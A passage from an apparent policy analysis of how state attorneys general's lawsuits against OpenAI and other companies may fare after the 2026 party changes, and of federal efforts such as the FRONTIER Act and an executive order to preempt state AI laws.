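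Investigations are nearly as easy to abandon, and the public may never find out, because offices seldom confirm that they are investigating anyone. Alabama's next attorney general could close the state's inquiry into OpenAI without announcing it. If one state leaves a joint investigation, the others can continue, but the departing state may lose its own claims if it lets a tolling agreement expire.

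A lawsuit is more visible, but a state can usually withdraw it. Texas lets plaintiffs drop a case at almost any time before they finish presenting their evidence. In federal court, a plaintiff needs the defendant's consent or a judge's order once the defendant has answered the complaint. A company will rarely oppose the withdrawal of a case against it, but it may insist on a dismissal that bars the state from suing again. Without that condition, a later attorney general could refile.

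An outgoing attorney general can also drop cases before leaving office. Paxton's office dropped almost two dozen lawsuits in the month after the election, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he’ll scrutinize Paxton’s tenure* (2026). Nathan Johnson, the Democrat who will succeed him, thinks the office wanted to avoid the spectacle of a new attorney general throwing them out. The targets included a Muslim civil-rights group, a Latino voting-rights group, a Catholic charity that helps migrants, and doctors accused of mailing abortion pills into Texas. None of these is a company accused of cheating its customers, so the episode is better evidence about politically contentious suits than about cases like the one against OpenAI.

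A new attorney general can also end a dispute by abandoning an appeal. In June 2026 a federal judge in Boston stopped Paxton from pursuing a suit against ActBlue, a fundraising platform for Democrats. ActBlue had argued that the suit violated its free speech rights. Paxton appealed. If Johnson withdraws the appeal, the ruling against Texas will stand, and companies that want to block an attorney general will be able to cite it.

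#### Settlements and laws

A settlement contract survives a change of office because the company has already made its promises and may already have carried some of them out. The Straits Times (2026), in *Democratic attorney-general wins could reshape US lawsuits on abortion, immigration and more*, describes a lawsuit that Texas and 12 other Republican-led states brought against the asset managers BlackRock and Vanguard, among others, over climate policies that the states say reduced coal production. Vanguard settled in February for $29.5 million, while the case against BlackRock is still pending. At least two of the 13 states, Texas and Kansas, have incoming Democratic attorneys general who could withdraw from that case, but Vanguard would not get its money back if they did.

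Rules are more fragile than payments because someone has to check that the company is following them. For example, a later attorney general could relax the conditions on OpenAI's restructuring without asking a judge. Payments have more defenders. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Meta is paying its 2024 face-recognition settlement into the state treasury over several years, so legislators would notice if the money stopped.

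A new attorney general who wants to loosen a consent judgment has to ask the judge, who will normally expect evidence that the facts or the law have changed significantly. The request is more likely to succeed if the company supports it, because the judge may then hear no opposing argument. That is less of a risk when a judgment has several enforcers, as the Meta judgment does.

Statutes are the hardest to remove, but they are among the easiest for an attorney general to ignore. In *How Texas is already breaking from Ken Paxton's conservative agenda* (Rahman, 2026), political scientist Brandon Rottinghaus says Johnson "can dismantle much of Paxton's agenda without changing a single law". Johnson has said he won't enforce a law on which bathrooms transgender people may use. He also won't defend at the US Supreme Court a law that requires schools to display the Ten Commandments, according to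 *Texas Republicans built the attorney general’s office into a conservative machine* (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026). He says he will refuse only when a law is unconstitutional, not whenever he dislikes it.

An attorney general who doubted an AI law could take the same position, because companies often argue that such laws violate free speech. California's SB 53 would be especially exposed, since only the attorney general can seek its penalties. The table therefore ranks the forms by how hard they are to abolish. A consent judgment that dozens of governments can enforce would probably do more to keep a company complying after an election than a statute with a single enforcer.

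### The private lawyers' contract and fees

A new attorney general also inherits the state's contract with any private law firm. A client can normally fire its lawyers at any time but may still owe them a fee. Many courts award a fired contingency-fee lawyer the reasonable value of the work already done, but only if the client eventually recovers money. Others award the agreed share if the client had no good reason to end the contract. If the state drops the case, there is usually no money to share.

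Iowa's rules leave decisions about a case to the state, so the firm that filed Iowa's suit against OpenAI can't continue it against the wishes of Bird's successor, Nate Willems. A dispute is more likely if Willems keeps the suit and gives it to his own staff. The October complaints share so much text that it would be hard to say how many hours the firm spent on Iowa's case.

Mostly, though, the arrangement gives a successor a reason to continue. The firm has already written the complaint, carries the cost, and can spread the work over seven other states. Dropping the suit would save Iowa almost nothing and give up its chance of a payment. This helps cases last, but it could also keep a weak case going because the office doesn't have to pay for it.

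Texas had an earlier dispute of this kind. Dan Morales, a Democratic attorney general, won a $17 billion tobacco settlement in 1998 with the help of private lawyers. John Cornyn, a Republican, took over the office a year later and went to court to investigate how Morales had hired the lawyers and what they were paid. Cornyn had reason to challenge the fees, but not the settlement itself, because it brought the state income. The settlement survived, and Texas still collects the money.

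### Two offices that changed party during the Meta case

The Meta litigation is the best recent test of whether a joint case survives a change of party. Most of the states sued in October 2023 and settled in August 2026. Between those dates, two of the participating offices changed party in opposite directions.

| State | At filing, October 2023 | At settlement, August 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
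| Pennsylvania | Michelle Henry, Democrat | Dave Sunday, Republican, in office from January 2025 | Signed |
| Virginia | Jason Miyares, Republican | Jay Jones, Democrat, in office from January 2026 | Signed |

Neither successor treated the case as the other party's project, and after Sunday signed, his office said it was still pursuing other social media companies.

Two offices are a small sample. If each office that changed party had a 30 percent chance of dropping out, both would still have stayed about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Staying also took little effort, because the lead states did most of the work, and leaving would have been expensive. If the states divided the money by population, the guaranteed $43 per resident would give Pennsylvania about $560 million and Virginia about $370 million.

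Florida was the only original lead state to refuse the deal. Its attorney general was a Republican throughout, though the person changed when James Uthmeier was appointed to fill a vacancy after the suit began. In the Meta case, no state left the coalition because its office changed party, but Florida may have left because one Republican replaced another.

### Successors who walked away

Successors sometimes abandon action against companies. When Kris Mayes, a Democrat, took over from a Republican in Arizona in 2023, she withdrew the state from joint investigations of banks and other financial firms over their climate and social policies. Republican attorneys general had started those investigations, and Democrats mostly thought the firms had done nothing wrong.

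More examples could follow in 2027. Paxton sued Pfizer over its statements about its Covid-19 vaccine, and Kobach filed similar claims in Kansas. Paxton also sued Kenvue, which makes the painkiller Tylenol, alleging that it hid a link between the drug and autism. Both companies deny wrongdoing, and The Straits Times reports that there is no firm scientific evidence for the link. Johnson told Reuters that "everything will be examined", and *Democratic wins in state AG races give Trump a new headache* (Rosenzweig-Ziff, 2026) reports that he has singled out the office's claims about autism and vaccines for review.

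All of these cases, like those against Meta and OpenAI, are formally about consumer protection or antitrust, but here the parties disagree about whether the companies did anything harmful. Almost nobody in either party defends what Instagram did to teenagers, and that agreement probably protected the Meta case more than its legal form did. For any pending suit, it is therefore useful to check whether the other party's attorneys general have brought similar claims, as they have in OpenAI's case.

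### The November 2026 results

Democrats won the office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The Kansas race was the closest. Kobach had not conceded on election night (Koranda, 2026, *Chris Mann declares victory in race for Kansas attorney general*), but The Straits Times later confirmed his defeat. In Arizona, Mayes won re-election (Schutsky, 2026, *Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes wins reelection, Associated Press calls race*). NPR's *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system* (2026) also lists Alaska, where the incoming Democratic governor has chosen a new attorney general.

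If no other office changes party, the balance moves as follows. The counts include the District of Columbia and leave out the territories.

| Group | Before the election | After the new officials take over |
|---|---|---|
| All attorneys general | 27 Republicans, 24 Democrats | 21 Republicans, 30 Democrats |
| Signatories of the joint Meta settlement | 25 Republicans, 23 Democrats | 20 Republicans, 28 Democrats |
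| States that wrote to OpenAI in August | 15 Republicans | 12 Republicans, 3 Democrats |
| States that sued OpenAI on 14 October | 7 Republicans, 1 Democrat | 5 Republicans, 3 Democrats |

States with Democratic attorneys general will be home to about seven in ten Americans, according to NPR. The party will hold enough offices to bring a case in a majority of states without any Republicans. For a 40-office case, Democrats would still need at least ten Republicans, and Republicans would need at least 19 Democrats.

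Swain Wood, a lawyer at WilmerHale who advises companies on attorneys general, told NPR that he expects more bipartisan coalitions on economic issues. The new Democrats in Republican-leaning states will face hard re-election fights, and a popular case with Republican partners is safer for them than a purely Democratic one. This is plausible for Iowa and Kansas but less clear for the party as a whole, because Democrats need partners less with 30 offices than they did with 24. NPR also notes that local businesses, including multinational companies, will pressure the newcomers.

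A transfer of power can slow a case before the new attorney general takes office. On 5 November, two days after the election, a federal judge in Atlanta paused a dispute over Georgia's congressional maps because of "impending changes" in the attorney general's office. OpenAI could ask judges in Iowa, Kansas and Texas for similar pauses. The outgoing attorneys general could also settle before they leave, which would bind their successors to terms the successors did not negotiate.

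### Iowa, Kansas and Texas against OpenAI

The incoming officials' general plans mostly suggest that they will keep the suits. Willems has promised to revive the Iowa office's consumer protection division, according to Rosenzweig-Ziff, and a case about chatbots and children would fit that promise well. Chris Mann, who won in Kansas, wants to move the office "away from political agendas" and will review every lawsuit he inherits from Kobach. Rosenzweig-Ziff doesn't mention OpenAI when describing the winners' plans.

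Mann would find it difficult to regard the Kansas suit as one of Kobach's political cases with Mayes as a fellow plaintiff. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Kobach compared the effort to the states' joint opioid litigation when he and three other attorneys general announced it at the Iowa Capitol. The Kansas petition rests on the state's consumer fraud law, which a Democrat has no reason to dislike.

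The Texas case is harder to predict. Paxton sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under consumer protection law (Kite, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). He filed the suit less than two weeks before the election, while Elon Musk was helping to fund his Senate campaign (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). Johnson ran against corruption and has promised to examine how Paxton used the office. A successor has a more obvious reason to be suspicious of why this suit was filed than of any other suit against OpenAI.

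But the suit falls within Johnson's stated priorities, which are consumer protection and antitrust, according to Asch (2026), in *Texas’ new attorney general wants to focus on consumer protection*, and his other interviews. In August he proposed an "AI audit" to review how Texas could update its consumer protection, competition and employment laws to address harm from AI, according to Axios' *Texas AG candidate unveils "AI audit" plan* (2026). Dropping the state's only suit against the best-known AI company would fit poorly with that plan. He could keep the suit and have his own staff check the evidence, which would also answer any claim by OpenAI that Texas sued as a favour to Musk.

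Staffing may be a bigger obstacle to continuing a case than politics. Paxton set up a unit in 2024 to enforce privacy law against large technology companies, but Johnson inherits an office that has lost many of its lawyers and says he must rebuild it. Even if nobody decides to end a suit, it can stall because nobody has time to read the documents.

A successor could also continue a suit but narrow it. A new attorney general who wanted a quick result for teenagers could drop the demands about agent testing and self-improving models in return for money and better parental controls. The public would still see an open case against OpenAI, but it would no longer affect how the company develops its models.

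### How much a second party adds

Support from both parties should make a case last longer, unless the parties always lose interest together. Suppose each party has a 30 percent chance of losing interest in a kind of case during one election cycle, and that a case lapses only when every party pursuing it has lost interest. A single-party case then lapses 30 percent of the time. If the two parties' reasons for losing interest are independent, a case that both pursue lapses 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the time.

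The gap between the single-party case and the two-party case grows over time. If both parties start each cycle equally interested, the single-party case has a 51 percent chance of lapsing within two cycles, compared with 17 percent for the two-party case.

The assumption of independence is the weak point. Some events would end both parties' interest at once, such as federal preemption of state AI laws, or a Supreme Court ruling that a chatbot's answers are protected speech. Let c be the chance of such an event in a cycle, and q the chance that a party loses interest for reasons of its own when no such event happens. To keep each party's total risk at 30 percent, q has to be 1 − 0.7 ÷ (1 − c). The chance that a two-party case lapses is then:

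P = c + (1 − c) × q²

| Chance of a shared cause (c) | Single-party case lapses | Two-party case lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 9% |
| 10% | 30% | 14% |
| 20% | 30% | 21% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% |

If the chance of a shared cause is 20 percent, having a second party removes less than a third of the risk. At 30 percent it removes none, because anything that ended one party's interest would also end the other's.

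The 30 percent figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that a party's attorneys general either all care or all don't. Real coalitions lose offices one at a time. The October group kept five Republican offices even in a very bad year for the party, so losing Iowa and Kansas would have shrunk the group but not ended it. If Willems and Mann continue their suits, a group that began with one Democrat will have three, and OpenAI will find it harder to wait for either party to lose interest.

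## How a change in Washington affects state enforcement

As a result of the November elections, Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, while Donald Trump remains president for two more years. Federal officials can affect state enforcement by pulling out of cases they share with the states or by trying to displace the laws that state attorneys general enforce. Pulling out has done less damage than one might expect. Displacing state law could do more, but the administration has achieved little of it so far.

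### When the federal government leaves a joint case

States can continue an antitrust case alone because Congress lets state attorneys general sue under federal antitrust law in their own right. In the classic example, the US Justice Department, under President Clinton, and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998 for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, and a trial judge ordered a break-up. In June 2001 an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had broken the law but threw out the break-up order. That November the department, now under President Bush, settled on much milder terms.

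Of the eighteen states still in the case, nine accepted the settlement, while the other nine and the District of Columbia refused it.

| Decision | Democratic attorneys general | Republican attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Kentucky, Louisiana, Maryland, Michigan, New York, North Carolina, Wisconsin | Illinois, Ohio |
| Refused | California, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Massachusetts, Minnesota, West Virginia | Kansas, Utah |

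The nine states that accepted the Republican administration's deal with Microsoft and the nine that refused it each had seven Democratic and two Republican attorneys general, so party doesn't explain which states refused. Local industry may explain some of it, since two of the states that refused were home to Microsoft's rivals, Sun Microsystems in California and Novell in Utah.

At first the holdouts gained very little. In November 2002 a federal judge rejected most of their demands and gave them a judgment much like the federal settlement. Only Massachusetts pursued its appeal to the end, and it lost in June 2004. But the separate judgment proved useful in 2007, when the main terms were about to expire and the Justice Department opposed extending them. A group of states, including several of the holdouts, asked for more time, and the judge gave them two more years.

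The states have done much better against Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster. The Justice Department sued it in May 2024, under President Biden, and 40 attorneys general had joined by that August. According to Houghton's *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (2026), the department settled one week into the trial in March 2026. The settlement let Live Nation keep Ticketmaster but required it to give up 13 venues, cap some service fees and set aside $280 million for the states' money claims.

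The attorneys general of 33 states and the District of Columbia continued the case against Live Nation after the federal government settled. Democrats held only 24 attorney general offices, so at least ten of these 34 were Republicans. On 15 April the jury unanimously found against Live Nation on every core federal antitrust claim and found that fans had paid an average of $1.72 too much per ticket. Federal law triples that amount to $5.16. At that rate, the damages would exceed the $280 million in the federal deal if they covered more than about 54 million tickets.

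The verdict has not yet led to a payment or a break-up. Live Nation has asked the judge to overturn it and to exclude the states' damages expert. The trial on remedies could start in February 2027, and appeals could last into 2028. The Justice Department argues that its deal helps artists and venues much sooner than anything the states could win, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*. The department may be right about the timing, but the judge still has to decide whether the deal is in the public interest. In October, Live Nation disclosed contacts with the White House before the settlement, including a February call between Trump and the company's chief executive. Law360's *AGs Have 'Significant Concerns' With DOJ's Live Nation Deal* reports that attorneys general from both parties have asked to see how the department and Live Nation negotiated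 the deal.

A second set of enforcers is useful because a company that wins over one president still has to deal with the states. The call illustrates this, though it doesn't prove that Trump ordered the settlement.

A new administration doesn't always abandon federal enforcement. The Google search case began under Trump, went to trial under Biden and continued after Trump returned. The FTC and seven states are also still suing Live Nation over hidden fees and ticket resale.

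None of the states suing OpenAI has a federal partner that could withdraw. Their suits rely on state law, so the second mechanism is the more serious one for AI.

### The attempts to displace state AI laws

Only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress has given it, can preempt a state law.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI. It exempted general laws that treat AI like comparable products, so most consumer protection cases would probably have survived. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which legislators were still drafting, would have been unenforceable. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*. Trump then asked Congress to put a similar provision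 in the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out in December.

Days later he signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), he told the US attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge states' AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws also lose access to some federal broadband money. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. That is correct, but the order relies instead on lawsuits, which a judge has to decide, and on states' fear of losing money.

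Congress has since considered narrower bills. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have barred state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In July they introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to publish risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents. In return, Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those three areas.

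The table shows what each proposal would do to the two kinds of law that matter most here.

| Proposal | Status | General consumer protection law | State laws on severe AI risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban (2025) | Removed by the Senate | Mostly kept | Unenforceable |
| Executive order (December 2025) | In force | Not displaced | Exposed to federal lawsuits and funding cuts |
| White House recommendations (March 2026) | Not enacted | Kept | Displaced where they regulate development |
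| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Draft | Mostly kept | Displaced for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Pending | Kept | Displaced on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Trahan's version (November 2026) | Proposed | Kept | Kept if stricter than the federal rules |

Trahan's version, which she published after the elections, uses "floor preemption". It would override state laws that protect people less than the federal law and leave more protective ones in place. Someone would have to decide which laws are more protective, and that is not always obvious. For example, a state might demand faster incident reports but weaker audits.

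The FRONTIER Act would not affect most of the lawsuits against OpenAI, because it preserves generally applicable law and protections for minors. Developers would still have to publish their frameworks, so an attorney general could sue a company for breaking its published promises. The demands about research are less secure. If a judge granted Florida's request to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, the company would probably argue that the order imposed a new obligation on a developer, even if it was based on an existing law.

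Another bill, the KIDS Act, threatens the children's cases more directly. It would preempt state laws on many online harms to minors, including harm from AI chatbots, and a bipartisan group of attorneys general opposed it in May (statement by Washington's attorney general, Nick Brown, in the Islands' Sounder, 2026). If it also applied to general consumer protection suits, it would weaken the part of the OpenAI cases on which the two parties agree most.

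### Colorado's law in court

Colorado is the only state whose AI law has faced a federal challenge so far. Its 2024 AI Act tried to prevent automated decisions from discriminating against people in areas such as housing and jobs. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). The company argued that the law's key terms were too vague, that Colorado was regulating development in other states, and that the law would violate its free speech rights by forcing it to change how it trained its chatbot, Grok.

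The Justice Department asked to join xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law on 24 April, saying that the law required AI systems to "incorporate discriminatory ideology". Three days later a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. The court never issued that ruling. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notifying people, which EPIC says drops many of the original's safety and testing requirements.

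The lawsuit probably strengthened the case for a retreat that was already under way. The law had faced industry pressure for some time, and a working group that Polis had convened published its own proposal for revising it before xAI sued. The main legal consequence is that nobody knows whether the three arguments would have worked. A developer could use all of them against SB 53, although SB 53 would be harder to call vague because it mostly requires a company to publish and follow its own plan.

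On 1 July the FTC voted to seek comments on a policy statement that treats laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. Companies that "alter or steer" a model's output to comply with such laws could be deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, points out that Colorado had already repealed the law the administration was using as its example. The proposal would use federal consumer protection law to discourage companies from obeying state law. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law, but a company facing conflicting state and federal demands might still obey the FTC.

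### Did loyalty to Trump keep Republicans quiet?

On 25 November 2025, shortly after Trump asked for the defence-bill provision, 36 attorneys general sent Congress a letter opposing it, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. The signatories were 22 Democrats, 11 of the 28 Republicans then in office and three attorneys general from territories. Colorado's Phil Weiser, the only Democrat who did not sign, wrote to Congress himself.

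The natural comparison is with the May 2025 letter against the first moratorium, sent before Trump had campaigned for the idea so openly. That letter had 40 signatories, and at least 12 must have been Republicans, even if every Democrat and all five territories signed. The number of Republicans therefore fell by at least one, but a minimum that low can't show a large effect, so other joint letters are a better test.

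| Letter | Republicans who signed | Democrats who signed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, to AI companies on chatbots and children | 24 of 28 | 18 of 23 |
| November 2025, against blocking state AI laws | 11 of 28 | 22 of 23 |
| December 2025, to AI companies on chatbot safety | 21 of 28 | 18 of 23 |
| February 2026, against preemption in a children's safety bill | 18 of 27 | 20 of 24 |
| September 2026, for federal AI rules without preemption | 1 of 27 | 24 of 24 |

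Fourteen of the 17 Republican attorneys general who did not sign in November had signed the August letter. Only one Republican, the attorney general of Kansas, signed in November but not in August. If Republicans who signed only once were equally likely to do so in either month, a split this lopsided would happen about once in a thousand times.

The two letters asked for different things, so some of the 14 may have cared more about children than about who regulates AI. The February letter helps separate that explanation from loyalty, because it also objected to preemption. The National Association of Attorneys General's *40 State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Congress* (2026) lists eight states whose Republican attorneys general signed it but had not signed the November letter. They were evidently willing to defend state power when it didn't mean opposing the president's AI policy.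 This is consistent with loyalty, but also with the fact that protecting children online is more popular than protecting state AI laws.

Party loyalty seems to have kept some Republican attorneys general silent without leading them to support the ban. Cohen Seglias notes that neither party's association of attorneys general sent its own letter, and that officials in several states missing from the joint letter opposed the ban separately. Arkansas's Republican attorney general praised the ban's removal, and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, publicly rejected the ban. Eleven Republican attorneys general opposed Trump directly, and those from Utah and New Hampshire helped lead the effort.

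The September 2026 letter was much more partisan than the "bipartisan" label in press releases suggests. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) lists as signatories every Democratic attorney general, Oklahoma's Republican attorney general and American Samoa's attorney general. The 26 signatories wanted federal oversight of safety testing and international cooperation to pace AI development. Republicans could object to those proposals for reasons unrelated to Trump, so their absence is weak evidence of loyalty to him.

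### One federal rule or many enforcers

Supporters of a single federal rule argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country and can't build a different one for each state. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. OpenAI, Google and Meta have also asked for national standards.

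Supporters also worry that having so many elected enforcers could lead to conflicting court orders, with one judge requiring a precaution that another judge's order makes impossible. They also worry that an attorney general could sue to please a donor or win votes, as some suspect of Texas's suit against OpenAI.

The states reply that Congress has had years to write a rule and has not. In the November letter, the attorneys general warned that blocking state laws with nothing to replace them "risks disastrous consequences", Insurance Journal reported. They also argue that states can respond faster to new dangers and that specific laws, such as those on deepfakes, complement their older consumer protection statutes, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*.

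The FRONTIER Act's supporters have a weak case that the state frontier AI laws form a conflicting patchwork. California, New York and Illinois cover the same developers and share a definition of an incident, and a company that reports within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in all three. Court orders in the OpenAI cases are more likely to conflict. The Act would displace the three laws but leave the lawsuits in place, so it would do little about the more likely source of conflict.

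The complaint about political motives applies to federal enforcers too. Live Nation's contacts with the White House look no better than Paxton's ties to Musk. A federal rule with only one federal enforcer could also lapse after a single election.

One compromise would be a national rule that states can enforce, as they do with the federal children's privacy law. The attorneys general asked for that power in September, along with a promise of no preemption, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, Weiser conceded that a patchwork of state laws is a risk and was more open to preemption, provided that the federal law was strong and states could enforce it. Such a law would address concerns about conflicting rules, though developers would still face dozens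 of enforcers. LawAI, a legal think tank, opposed the June draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

### What each side can block from January 2027

Bills that the current Congress has not passed will lapse in early January, so the FRONTIER Act and the KIDS Act would have to be reintroduced. After that, Democratic leaders in either house can stop a preemption bill by not holding a vote on it. They can also keep preemption out of the defence and budget bills, where its supporters tried to add it in 2025.

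Trump can veto any bill Democrats pass, including a version of the FRONTIER Act with floor preemption. An override takes two-thirds of both houses, and Democrats will be well short of that in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes there, so Republican senators can block them before they reach him. He has reason to dislike Trahan's version because it would let states keep stricter rules on AI development, which his administration wants to end.

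Congress has less control over what the administration does alone. It can question the task force's lawyers in public and try to cut their funding, but Trump would have to sign the spending bill. He can keep withholding broadband money, and the Justice Department can keep settling cases it shares with the states.

A bargain is still possible, since developers want a single rule and Democrats want a strict one. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. If the two sides only block each other, the states benefit, because California's law stays in force and New York's and Illinois's begin to apply. The administration's remaining option is to persuade a judge to strike down one of the frontier laws. That requires no vote in Congress, but the administration has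 not yet won such a ruling against any state's AI law.
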